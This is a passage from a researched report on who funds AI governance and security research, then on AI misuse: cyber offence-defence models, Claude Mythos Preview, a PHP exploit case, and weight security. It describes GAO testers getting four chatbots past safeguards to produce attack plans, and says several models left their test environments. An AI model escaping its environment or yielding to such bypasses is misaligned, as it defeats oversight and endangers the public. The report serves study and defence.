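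Mykel Kochenderfer, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics, and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution lead one of the projects. They plan to build AI agents that search satellite photographs, video and documents in several languages for signs that a country is secretly building nuclear facilities or buying parts for them. Researchers have already shown that AI can find such signs in large collections of satellite images. The new project combines those images with video and documents, and the team also plans a standard test of whether the system works reliably.

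Another team is building a bilingual AI interviewer to find out why people in China are so much more enthusiastic about AI than Americans. The third team is studying groups of AI agents that write and summarise public comments for government agencies. It will use closed US-China trade cases to test whether an official gets a different summary when the agents run on a Chinese model rather than an American one.

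In return for the funding, the nuclear team must send the sponsors a brief report after six months, in early 2027, and a final report within a month of finishing. It must also present its results at a Stanford event and produce at least one academic publication and one for policymakers, such as a policy brief. HAI's policy staff can help produce the policymaker publication and get it to officials.

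By asking for original data, recommendations and a result within a year, the sponsors favoured some questions over others, though they have no control over what the satellite photographs show. A historian who wanted to spend three years in the archives finding out how inspectors missed an earlier weapons programme would have had little chance of funding. The field is also small enough for sponsors and recipients to overlap. Zegart is a senior fellow at both sponsoring institutions and commented on the programme in its announcement.

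Coefficient Giving ran a much larger operation, open to applicants from any country. Applicants began with a form meant to take no more than an hour, and most heard back within a week. Those who passed this stage wrote a full proposal, which took another two to six hours. If the proposal was also successful, a staff member investigated the grant and discussed the plan with the applicant, who could change it before they agreed on a budget. This discussion may improve a project, but it also gives the funder its best opportunity to alter it. A first grant was typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years.

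### The funder that appears most often

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its early support for this research included recommending two gifts to Yale University, totaling $299,320, for Allan Dafoe's work on the global politics of advanced AI. The gifts paid for two research assistants, travel, conferences, and Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance in Oxford.

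A much larger grant, $55 million over five years, launched CSET in January 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* argues that if AI kept advancing, governments would come under growing pressure to act, and that whether they acted well would depend on the advice they had. The funder also thought that American security officials cared too much about technological superiority. A country can be ahead and still suffer accidents or end up in an arms race that nobody wanted.

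Open Philanthropy took this argument from *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, wrote for CNAS, a Washington think tank. It disclosed that it had a stake in the report, having given CNAS $260,000 in August 2017 for outreach by Danzig. Danzig has since been listed among the smaller donors to both CNAS and CSET.

On its page about the CSET grant, the funder described three things that could go wrong. It might be too early for anyone to give useful advice, because the risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood. Attention from a new think tank might also lead to regulation before anyone knew how to regulate well. Finally, the case for the grant depended heavily on Matheny, and the funder wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

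Good Ventures records that the funder gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021. Matheny left for the White House that year, and in August, with Murdick in charge, the funder gave CSET a further $38.92 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Murdick told The Hoya that the original funding had been "basically a risk" and that the new money was validation. Once Matheny was at RAND, the funder supported both CSET and its former director.

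Together these three grants come to $101.92 million, which fits CSET's statement that its funding for 2019 to 2025 exceeded $100 million. However, CSET put the last increase at $42 million, about $3 million more than the August grant. Good Ventures' records list a separate award of $3.33 million for a CSET project on dual-use research in biology, which probably explains the difference. With that award, the increase comes to $42.25 million and the total to $105.25 million.

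RAND received several smaller gifts, including $5.5 million in April 2023. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* reports another $10.5 million that October, which Matheny divided among a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for China studies and a research fund. Good Ventures lists $2.5 million in April 2024, $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center in August 2024, and $2.5 million in May 2025. These five gifts total $27 million, and the funder made another in July 2024. Some of this money supports work that has little to do with AI.

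The funder's first four grants to CNAS totaled about half a million dollars. Two paid for Danzig's outreach and the working group on military AI. Another was a planning grant of $24,350 to explore possible projects, according to Open Philanthropy. In October 2020 the funder gave $116,744 for projects on AI and security, according to Open Philanthropy. In July 2022 it gave $5.15 million over three years for work on AI governance, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security*, and it later gave $8.32 million over another three years, according to Good Ventures. The six grants total just under $14 million.

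CNAS had to show results before it got large sums, while CSET received $55 million before it had published anything. The funder calls its approach "hits-based", meaning it accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. It said the CSET grant was the best chance it expected to have for some time to fill an important gap.

Coefficient Giving's call for proposals on AI governance closed on 25 January 2026. It covered six areas, including law, international agreements and AI company policies, but excluded work with little relevance to global catastrophe. Coefficient Giving told applicants that knowing the outlook behind its AI grants would probably improve their chances, though it expected many strong candidates to disagree with its staff.

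Coefficient Giving closed the call because it wanted its staff to spend more of their time looking for important gaps themselves. Lack of money was not the reason, and it expected its giving on AI governance to grow in 2026. The change may well be efficient if the staff are good judges of what is missing, but a researcher with an idea they have not thought of now has one fewer place to send it. More calls are likely, but Coefficient Giving had not decided when.

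### Other private donors

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran one of the earliest open calls for research proposals in this field, with money from Elon Musk. FLI had planned to give out about $6 million, but good proposals exceeded the money available, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. FLI chose 37 teams to share about $7 million, as it announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The programme was mainly about keeping AI systems "robust and beneficial", and governance was a minor part of it.

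By 2018 governance had a larger place in the Future of Life Institute's grants. The institute recommended $276,000 for Dafoe's Governance of AI Programme, and $224,747 for The Anh Han of Teesside University to study what would make competitors in an AI race keep to a safety agreement. Han used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population when successful ones attract imitators. The summaries in the institute's *2018 AI Grant Recipients* say that one of the programmes would produce academic publications and hold workshops and consultations with leading figures in AI development and policy.

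In 2024 FLI ran a later, much smaller call for designs of global institutions that could govern artificial general intelligence. It awarded six grants of $15,000 each, according to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities. The resulting papers came from Europe, the United States and South America. A grant of that size pays for a few months of one person's time, which may be enough to write a proposal but not to find out whether it would work.

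Older foundations came to AI from the study of war and cybersecurity. Carnegie Corporation of New York, founded in 1911, backed a two-year CNAS project on AI's role in international security and stability from September 2018, as described in its *Center for a New American Security*. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave CSET $2 million in November 2019 for its CyberAI programme. The foundation's *Georgetown University* lists four topics: an introduction to the subject, AI for attack, AI for defence, and the risk of accidents in cyber operations. Hewlett later added $3 million, bringing the total to $5 million over five years, according to CSET. The foundation also reports a 12-month grant of $275,000 to CSET as a whole in October 2024.

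These sums are small compared with Open Philanthropy's, but a centre that also has money from a second foundation can turn to it if its main sponsor loses interest.

Two donors well known in the field each gave RAND at least $100,000 in the 2025 financial year, though RAND gives no exact amounts. RAND lists Longview, which advises wealthy people on their giving, under unrestricted gifts. It lists Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, under directed gifts, which the donor assigns to a purpose.

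### Governments, universities and companies

Governments pay outside researchers, as IARPA did for the Belfer Center's 2017 study, and also employ their own. The most prominent government employers are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, credits both with excellent work in testing models.

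The British and American institutes started with very different budgets. In 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for the task force that became the AI Security Institute. The next year Congress provided up to $10 million to establish the American body, then called the AI Safety Institute. Both have since changed their names and tasks, so neither sum shows what they spend now. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, had spent more than five times the American sum to launch a single think tank in 2019.

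The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, so its budget pays for regulation as well as studies. The same staff and tests may be used for both, which makes it hard to say how much Europe spends on research alone.

Funding from defence and intelligence agencies is even harder to trace. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, has a budget of roughly $4 billion a year, but it covers everything from aircraft to medicine. The US government publishes the total national intelligence budget but keeps most agencies' shares secret, so outsiders do not know IARPA's budget. Some recipients disclose individual payments. Between October 2024 and September 2025, CNAS received at least $500,000 from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, between $250,000 and $499,999 from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons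 of mass destruction, and between $100,000 and $249,999 from DARPA.

Foreign governments also pay American think tanks. At CNAS, the Japanese embassy was in the same funding band as the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Taiwan's representative office was in the same band as DARPA. Germany's Federal Agency for Foreign Affairs and Lithuania's defence ministry gave less. RAND's clients include the defence ministries of Australia, Britain, Denmark, Japan and the Netherlands, and several directorates of the European Commission. Some of these countries have few specialists of their own in the security of advanced AI, and commissioning a study abroad is quicker than building an institute. The resulting studies may reflect what American analysts find important.

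Universities mostly contribute small sums. Stanford's three grants add up to $300,000. Harvard's Belfer Center and engineering school run a similar fund together, and the center's *2026 Faculty Award Winners* announced its second round of winners. Such money seldom pays for a permanent team, but it is useful for getting a political scientist and a computer scientist to work together for the first time, since few outside sponsors would fund a pair with no record of joint work.

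AI companies also give money to outside researchers. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as giving between $1 million and just under $10 million. The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an association that leading AI companies set up in 2023, gave CSET between $200,000 and $499,999. Microsoft, Apple and Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, each gave between $15,000 and $199,999. Amazon was among the largest donors to CNAS in 2024–25, and its cloud division made a separate gift. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia gave CNAS smaller sums.

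Several of these companies have a direct interest in what the think tanks study. Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips whose export CSET and CNAS analyse, though its gifts to CSET have been only between $2,500 and $14,999. CSET requires its staff to disclose outside interests and may keep a researcher off a project because of them. CNAS says it has sole editorial control over its work and takes no institutional positions. The wider dispute about sponsors' influence includes whether such rules are enough.

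### RAND's revenue in 2025

RAND publishes more about its income than most think tanks, and its figures show how one large organisation combines different kinds of funding. Its revenue in the 2025 financial year was $469.7 million, after subtracting subcontractor payments and RAND-initiated research.

| Source | Revenue ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defence department and other national security agencies, Air Force, Army | 184.9 | 39% |
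| Contributions and foundations | 91.4 | 19% |
| Department of Health and Human Services and related agencies | 72.6 | 15% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 58.3 | 12% |
| Other federal agencies | 18.4 | 4% |
| State and local governments | 13.8 | 3% |
| Governments outside the US and international NGOs | 11.8 | 3% |
| Other nonprofits, universities, companies and other sources | 18.5 | 4% |

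The defence figure combines three entries in RAND's accounts: $82.1 million from the office of the defence secretary (now officially the secretary of war) and other national security agencies, $55.7 million from the Air Force and $47.1 million from the Army. Including other departments, the federal government supplies 71 percent of RAND's funding. Philanthropy supplies about a fifth, with $59.2 million in contributions and $32.2 million from foundations. Companies provide only $2.9 million.

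These figures cover all of RAND, so they do not show who pays for its work on AI. RAND also studies schools, hospitals, housing and the care of veterans, and its sponsors include the American College of Emergency Physicians, the Los Angeles Unified School District and a science centre in Sitka, Alaska. If the Army paid for a study of AI in command posts or one on recruitment, either would be counted in the same $47.1 million. The Pentagon's share of funding for RAND's research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be much lower than the overall 39 percent, because RAND says it uses philanthropy for questions that are too new for its clients, and AGI is a good example.

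The accounts show how exposed the organisation is to a single sponsor. If one foundation stopped giving, RAND would barely be affected, but a centre inside it that depended on that foundation's gifts might have to close.

### How concentrated the money is

No public source totals spending on this research, so nobody can calculate any one funder's share. Records for single organisations give a partial answer. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which compiles US tax filings, lists $50.0 million in grants to RAND from 39 sources between 2020 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $39.3 million of that, or 79 percent, all in 2023 and 2024. Columbia University came next with $3.0 million, and Founders Pledge gave $1.0 million.

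The 79 percent comes from records that cover only organisations filing the relevant tax forms, so it leaves out government contracts and gifts from individuals. Spread over two years, the $39.3 million is about 4 percent of RAND's annual revenue at the 2025 level. It is well above the gifts described on the funder's pages about emerging technology, which suggests that Good Ventures also supports other work at RAND.

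CSET has depended on the same source far more. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top band of its donor list, and Hewlett has given about a twentieth as much. In 2023 Good Ventures paid CSET $17.89 million, according to Grantable. That year it also gave $10.5 million to RAND and $11.8 million to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government offices. These three payments made up about a ninth of the foundation's giving that year, most of which went to other causes, such as health programmes in poor countries.

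Coefficient Giving was also in the top band of donors at CNAS in 2024–25, and gave at least $1 million in 2025 to the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, according to the Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026). However, both also had other large donors, including the US defence department. Dependence on Coefficient Giving seems greatest in organisations founded to study emerging technology, and weaker in older ones that added AI to an existing programme.

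CSET's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is missing from its list of 2025 donors (CSET, 2026). The two largest donors that year were Google.org and an individual, Craig Falls, who each gave at least $1 million. CSET lists gifts in bands, and the minimums add up to about $2.4 million, a small fraction of what Good Ventures paid in 2023. The actual total could be much higher, because gifts listed as "$1,000,000+" could be far larger than the minimum. The list also doesn't prove that Coefficient Giving has withdrawn, since CSET had said that its earlier grants would last through 2025 and may still have been spending them. But if nothing replaces those grants, CSET will have to shrink or depend more on companies and individuals.

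### What public records leave out

Think tanks often report donations in ranges, and the top range has no upper limit. CSET's donor list shows that Open Philanthropy gave more than $10 million, but the grant pages show over $100 million. *All Donors*, a table of donations to think tanks, warns that totals are minimums because they have to be calculated from the lower end of each range.

Money also passes through intermediaries. CNAS received between $250,000 and $499,999 from a firm called DALHAP Investments by way of RAND, which lists the same firm among its private-sector clients. Many wealthy people give through donor-advised funds, where they hand money to a charity that manages it and then recommend where it should go. The public record may name only the managing charity. RAND lists the National Philanthropic Trust twice, once with a note that Coefficient Giving had recommended the gift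 and once with no adviser named. Coefficient Giving also says it passes opportunities to more than 20 other philanthropists, whose grants need not appear on its own pages. Other donors are anonymous, including two that gave the Atlantic Council between $500,000 and $999,999.

Even a complete list of a think tank's donors would not show which reports each one funded. A think tank can pay for a single report with a general grant for the analyst's salary, a government contract for the data and a company's gift for the launch event. Readers can identify a report's sponsors only if its authors name them.

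Spending inside AI companies is the least visible. The companies employ people who work on the same questions as the think tanks, but they do not normally publish separate budgets for this work, and one salary may cover safety testing, policy research and product work. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the companies already spend more on these questions than all the foundations combined.

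## Misuse of AI and theft of AI systems

Much of the field's work on security addresses two questions: whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how the companies that build the strongest models can protect them from thieves and saboteurs. The answers affect each other, because giving a dangerous model only to trusted defenders achieves little if an attacker can copy it.

### Why more searching can help attackers first

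In a 2019 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that the offence-defence balance depends partly on how much the two sides invest, even when they invest equally. Theorists of war have mostly treated the balance as a property of an era and its weapons.

A wall along half of a country's border is of little use, because an attacker can go around it, but a wall twice as long may stop the attack altogether. France had this problem in 1940. Its Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German plan depended on the gap.

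A zero-day is a software flaw known to an attacker but not to the people responsible for the software. If a system contains N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D, the attackers can expect to have A × (N − D)/N zero-days, where (N − D)/N is the chance that the defenders missed a given flaw.

If attackers and defenders each independently find a share p of a program's 100 flaws, and defenders fix everything they find in time, attackers can still exploit 100p(1−p) flaws. That is 9 flaws when each side finds a tenth of them, 25 when each finds half, and 9 again when each finds nine tenths.

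The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little from hunting for software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result at low levels of effort. Two people searching a large program rarely find the same flaw, so the defenders' work hardly hinders attackers. But the number of flaws is finite, and once defenders have found most of them, attackers can find few that defenders have missed.

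Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern when a fully defended point is safe, a defender with enough resources can cover every point, a defender with fewer resources leaves gaps, and a single gap is enough for the attack to succeed. Missile attacks on a warship probably don't fit, because interceptors sometimes miss and, in large numbers, interfere with one another. If both sides double their missiles, about twice as many attacking missiles get through.

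### Slow patching and other complications

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. This may become less true if both use similar AI tools, which could lead them to the same flaws. Overlap would help defenders, because they can fix any flaw that both sides find.

It also assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. In practice they constantly add new ones, so defenders can only get ahead by finding flaws faster than they appear. The assumption that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws matters less, because Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a version where flaws become harder to find.

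The biggest problem is that a flaw defenders have found remains exploitable until someone writes a patch and everyone who runs the software installs it. If defenders fix only half of the flaws they find before an attack, the attackers in the illustration can still exploit 100p(1−p/2) flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Attackers keep, if defenders fix all they find in time | Attackers keep, if defenders fix half in time |
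|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

If defenders patch slowly, there is no turning point, and more searching by both sides always helps the attackers. If they fix 80 percent of their finds in time, the turning point comes when each side finds about 62 percent of the flaws. Even if both sides find 90 percent, the attackers can still use about 25 percent of all the flaws.

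The difference in how many flaws each side finds matters just as much. If defenders find 90 flaws and fix them all while attackers find 50, the attackers have only five left to use. A company can try to create this gap by giving defenders a better model than attackers have, or the same model earlier.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of CSET doubts that the balance is worth calculating. He points out that the term can refer to an attack's likelihood, damage or difficulty. A change in technology need not move all three in the same direction. His aim is to find technologies and policies that help defenders, whichever side is ahead.

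An average over all defenders can also hide those in most danger. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning to "trailing-edge" organisations, whose human staff face attackers who use AI. It observes that there are more flaws available than attackers can exploit. If attackers are short of labour rather than flaws, AI that supplies labour helps them even when nobody finds new flaws. A small hospital with an old server could be worse off while a large software company that uses the same AI to check its code becomes safer.

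### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, calls this programme, Project Glasswing, an example of differential access. Anthropic was trying to let defenders find more flaws than attackers, or 90 against 50 in the terms of the illustration.

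Anthropic said its Mythos model had uncovered thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Governments consulted banks about the risk, and by early May the White House was considering rules for the release of new models. Many security specialists were calmer, and a month after the announcement, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some of them thought the wider reaction was overblown.

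The most careful public assessment is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. It separates two skills that an attacker needs and that the debate had often mixed up. Discovery is finding a weakness in software, and exploitation is turning a known weakness into an attack that works.

The evidence on exploitation was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. The two models had performed equally well in some earlier comparisons, but those used a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

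In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The institute could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

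The evidence on discovery was harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

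The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked software tool, had already run several AI scanners on their code before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. This is a single case, and an unusually hard one, but it supports Epoch AI's view that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The practical gain may be that people waste less time on false alarms, because Mythos Preview can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

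Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. How long restricted access can delay this is disputed. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in models whose weights anyone can download had made the question moot. In the same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. A head start of several months is still valuable, but only if defenders use it to install fixes.

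### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. According to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. Another team then used AI to help build attacks that worked. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula would have counted these bugs as harmless from 2024 because defenders knew about them. The case also fits Epoch AI's finding that AI has recently improved more clearly at exploiting bugs than at finding them.

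Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the PHP patches were released, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the patches came out.

Attempted break-ins are easier to count than successful ones. CrowdSec, which sells protection against such attacks, counted requests from 1,187 internet addresses in the first five days. Its *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) nevertheless found no mass exploitation, because no public attack code worked reliably on a standard PHP installation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gave a similar account in late October.

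Installing the fixes was difficult even for people who wanted them. InfoQ described operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had arrived. Many servers run outdated versions. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that version 8.1 and older ones get no official fix, so their users have to upgrade or find some other protection.

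Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of hacks. But defenders had time because the attackers lacked a reliable method, and they cannot count on that again if AI keeps getting better at building exploits.

### Chatbots and physical attacks

Most AI models are available to anyone, so their developers rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It published the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence*.

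All four chatbots that GAO tested produced information that could help someone plan an attack. Two gave information about explosives, and two about attacks on the electrical grid. The safeguards triggered refusals, removed information or suspended accounts, but the testers got past them with common techniques. Each chatbot took less than 12 hours to produce a plan. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

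GAO's concern was that the chatbots assembled existing information in hours, while a person might need weeks or months. The tests are good evidence that determined people could get around the safeguards of the time, but weaker evidence about how much danger the chatbots add, because GAO did not report a comparison with testers who had only a search engine, and its staff did not have to carry out the plans. The tests also did not cover biological or chemical weapons.

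For those weapons, researchers try to measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do with a model than without it. In the usual design, one group gets a model and the internet, and another gets only the internet. Both groups do the same task, and experts can then score the results without knowing which group each person was in. Without the second group, researchers might credit the model with something people could have found anyway.

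In a study RAND published in January 2024, teams planned an imaginary biological attack. Plans from teams with a chatbot were not significantly more workable than plans from teams with only the internet. But a planning exercise doesn't test laboratory work, where amateurs are likely to have the most trouble. A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 therefore tested 153 novices on a series of harmless laboratory tasks. Those with AI models were no more likely to complete the whole series. They did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

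Neither result is conclusive for the models of late 2026, which are much stronger. A study with few participants can also miss a real effect, especially if very few people in either group succeed. Both studies were about biology, so they provide little evidence about chemical weapons.

Even a clear result would be hard to turn into a probability of attack. Suppose a project has five steps and an amateur has an even chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 3 percent. If a model made one step certain to succeed, that chance would rise to only about 6 percent. A model that helped with every step could raise it far more, but studies of a single step would not show this.

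Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that there is no agreed method for such calculations. They drew on a workshop of 22 experts and concentrated on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and some forms of loss of control. Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of an accident by breaking it into component failures and giving each a probability, because they know most of the ways a reactor can fail. There is no comparable list of failures for general-purpose AI systems. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act tells companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term.

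Biology may also lack the turning point that Garfinkel and Dafoe expect for software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that defenders could lose even with the better model. For example, an AI system that predicts how proteins behave may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker system. The paper doesn't measure this, but biology clearly differs from software, because a company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, while a new medicine must be tested and manufactured.

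### Five levels of protection

Restricted access and safeguards both fail if someone steals the model's weights. The thief can run the model without the company watching for misuse, and can train it further to remove its refusals.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, described 38 ways an attacker might steal a model's weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into a building. It also gave the field a common scale for security against such theft, with five levels defined by the strongest attacker that a company could probably keep out.

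| Security level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Defining the levels by attacker makes it harder for a company to mistake a list of precautions for security. For example, even excellent encryption will not stop an engineer who is allowed to download the weights. In 2026 a US jury found a former Google engineer guilty of economic espionage and of stealing confidential AI technology, the kind of threat that appears at level 3. The scale's weakness is that it is hard to prove a company has reached level 5, because testers would have to convincingly imitate a powerful state's best attack.

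Later work has concentrated on the higher security levels. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) discusses protecting American AI from nation-states. In the same year, Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, published design principles for running models on confidential computing hardware. Companies can encrypt weights in storage, but normally have to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware, so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine should not be able to read them.

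By July 2026 the levels still lacked detailed standards. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for standards that would specify the technical controls, access rules and monitoring required at levels 3 to 5, and how a company could verify that it complies. It also calls for similar protection for what it terms algorithmic insights, such as training methods and improvements in model design. A rival who learned these might be able to build an equivalent model without stealing any weights.

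Preventing sabotage requires different measures from preventing theft, because a saboteur who tampers with a model's training may not need to steal anything. Gekker and colleagues propose a system that records and verifies who changed what throughout training. It would have to slow training very little, since developers are unlikely to accept security that delays such an expensive process.

An AI system might also attack the computers it runs on, and Gekker and colleagues recommend studying how it could do so. This possibility became less remote in 2026, when several companies disclosed that models had left their test environments.

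### What "AI Security Priorities" ranked highest

Most of *AI Security Priorities* is about deciding which of these problems deserve attention first. Its authors include staff of RAND and Irregular, and its rankings draw on more than 20 experts. At the start, the researchers invited 30 experts to give interviews, and the five who did so helped them list 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts attended a workshop, where they suggested further projects and scored each one for importance. Seven others later estimated how much effort each would take.

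The workshop scores were converted before they were averaged, because the scoring guide had described the top scores as far more important than the middle ones. A score of 5 became 100, a 4 became 10, a 3 became 1, a 2 became 0 and a 1 became −10.

They then calculated a project's cost-effectiveness by multiplying its average effort by the number of existing projects plus one, and dividing its average importance by the result. Effort includes both money and the difficulty of coordinating people. The formula assumes that all projects on a problem share the credit equally, so a newcomer to a field with four existing projects gets a fifth of the value.

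| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National AI deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Rules for what AI agents may do in the outside world | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Methods for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-level security testing | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Shared hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

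The deterrence strategy ranked first for importance, scoring more than five times as high as the resource hub, which ranked first for cost-effectiveness. But the strategy's combined penalty for effort and existing work, calculated from the published figures, was about 68 times the hub's. A few capable people could build the hub, a public library of security guidance, but a deterrence strategy needs agreement among the State Department, the Treasury, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others. Gekker and colleagues observe that no office currently has the job of producing one.

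The cost-effectiveness ranking is more useful to someone with a modest budget and a year to spend, while the importance ranking is more useful to a president or national security adviser, who can order agencies to cooperate. The cost-effectiveness scores are less reliable than the importance scores because they depend on a count of publicly visible projects. Companies and governments do much of their security work in secret, so some problems may look more neglected than they are.

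Deterrence's first place depends on a few votes and on how the ratings were converted. With at most 14 people voting, its average of 46.89 is possible only if nine people scored it, giving four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. Those votes average 4.0 on the original five-point scale. The figures for sharing threat intelligence fit twelve votes, with five 5s, six 4s and a 3, which average 4.3. It would have beaten deterrence without the conversion, which gives great weight to a few high ratings. If one of the four people who gave deterrence a 5 had given it a 4, it would have dropped to seventh. The paper warns that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that small groups make the results sensitive to individual votes.

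The proposed strategy would aim to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI, for instance by preparing sanctions for the theft of model weights. It differs from deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. A detailed and mostly secret policy would guide officials, and a shorter public statement would warn adversaries. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the United States can often identify an attacker without being able to prove it in public. They also warn that announcing which AI assets matter most could show adversaries what to target.

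### The authors' commercial interests

Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which tests and audits the security of AI systems for AI companies and governments, and two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it. The paper's recommendations include specifications for security testing, methods for auditing AI companies and new security standards, which would expand the market for Irregular's services. A fourth author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the paper recommends risk management and permission rules for such agents. Gekker and colleagues disclose all of this, but their disclosure does not cover a fifth author's employer, Palo Alto Networks, which sells cybersecurity products.

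These interests do little to explain the two winning projects. Government officials would have to write a deterrence strategy, and a free library of guidance could even take some business from security consultants. The interests matter more for the two projects just below the hub, because both are close to what Irregular sells. Auditing methods had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, although the published top ten for cost-effectiveness omits them and they appear only under importance. Specifications for security testing came next.

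The workshop participants and the seven effort scorers supplied most of the numbers, so the research team could not simply choose the order, but it did have influence earlier in the process. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, and worked with RAND on the interviews behind the original list of projects. The team found participants largely through professional networks, and half of those at the workshop came from industry. People who test AI security for a living may sincerely believe that more testing is needed, and may know many others who agree.

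RAND sent the paper to reviewers with no financial stake in the outcome. They read the disclosure first and had to consider whether the method favoured the authors' companies. Reviewers can catch a recommendation that goes beyond the evidence, but they cannot show what a different group of experts would have chosen. A second workshop could show this if its organisers had no commercial interest and invited people from outside the authors' networks.

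## Races, deterrence and agreements between states

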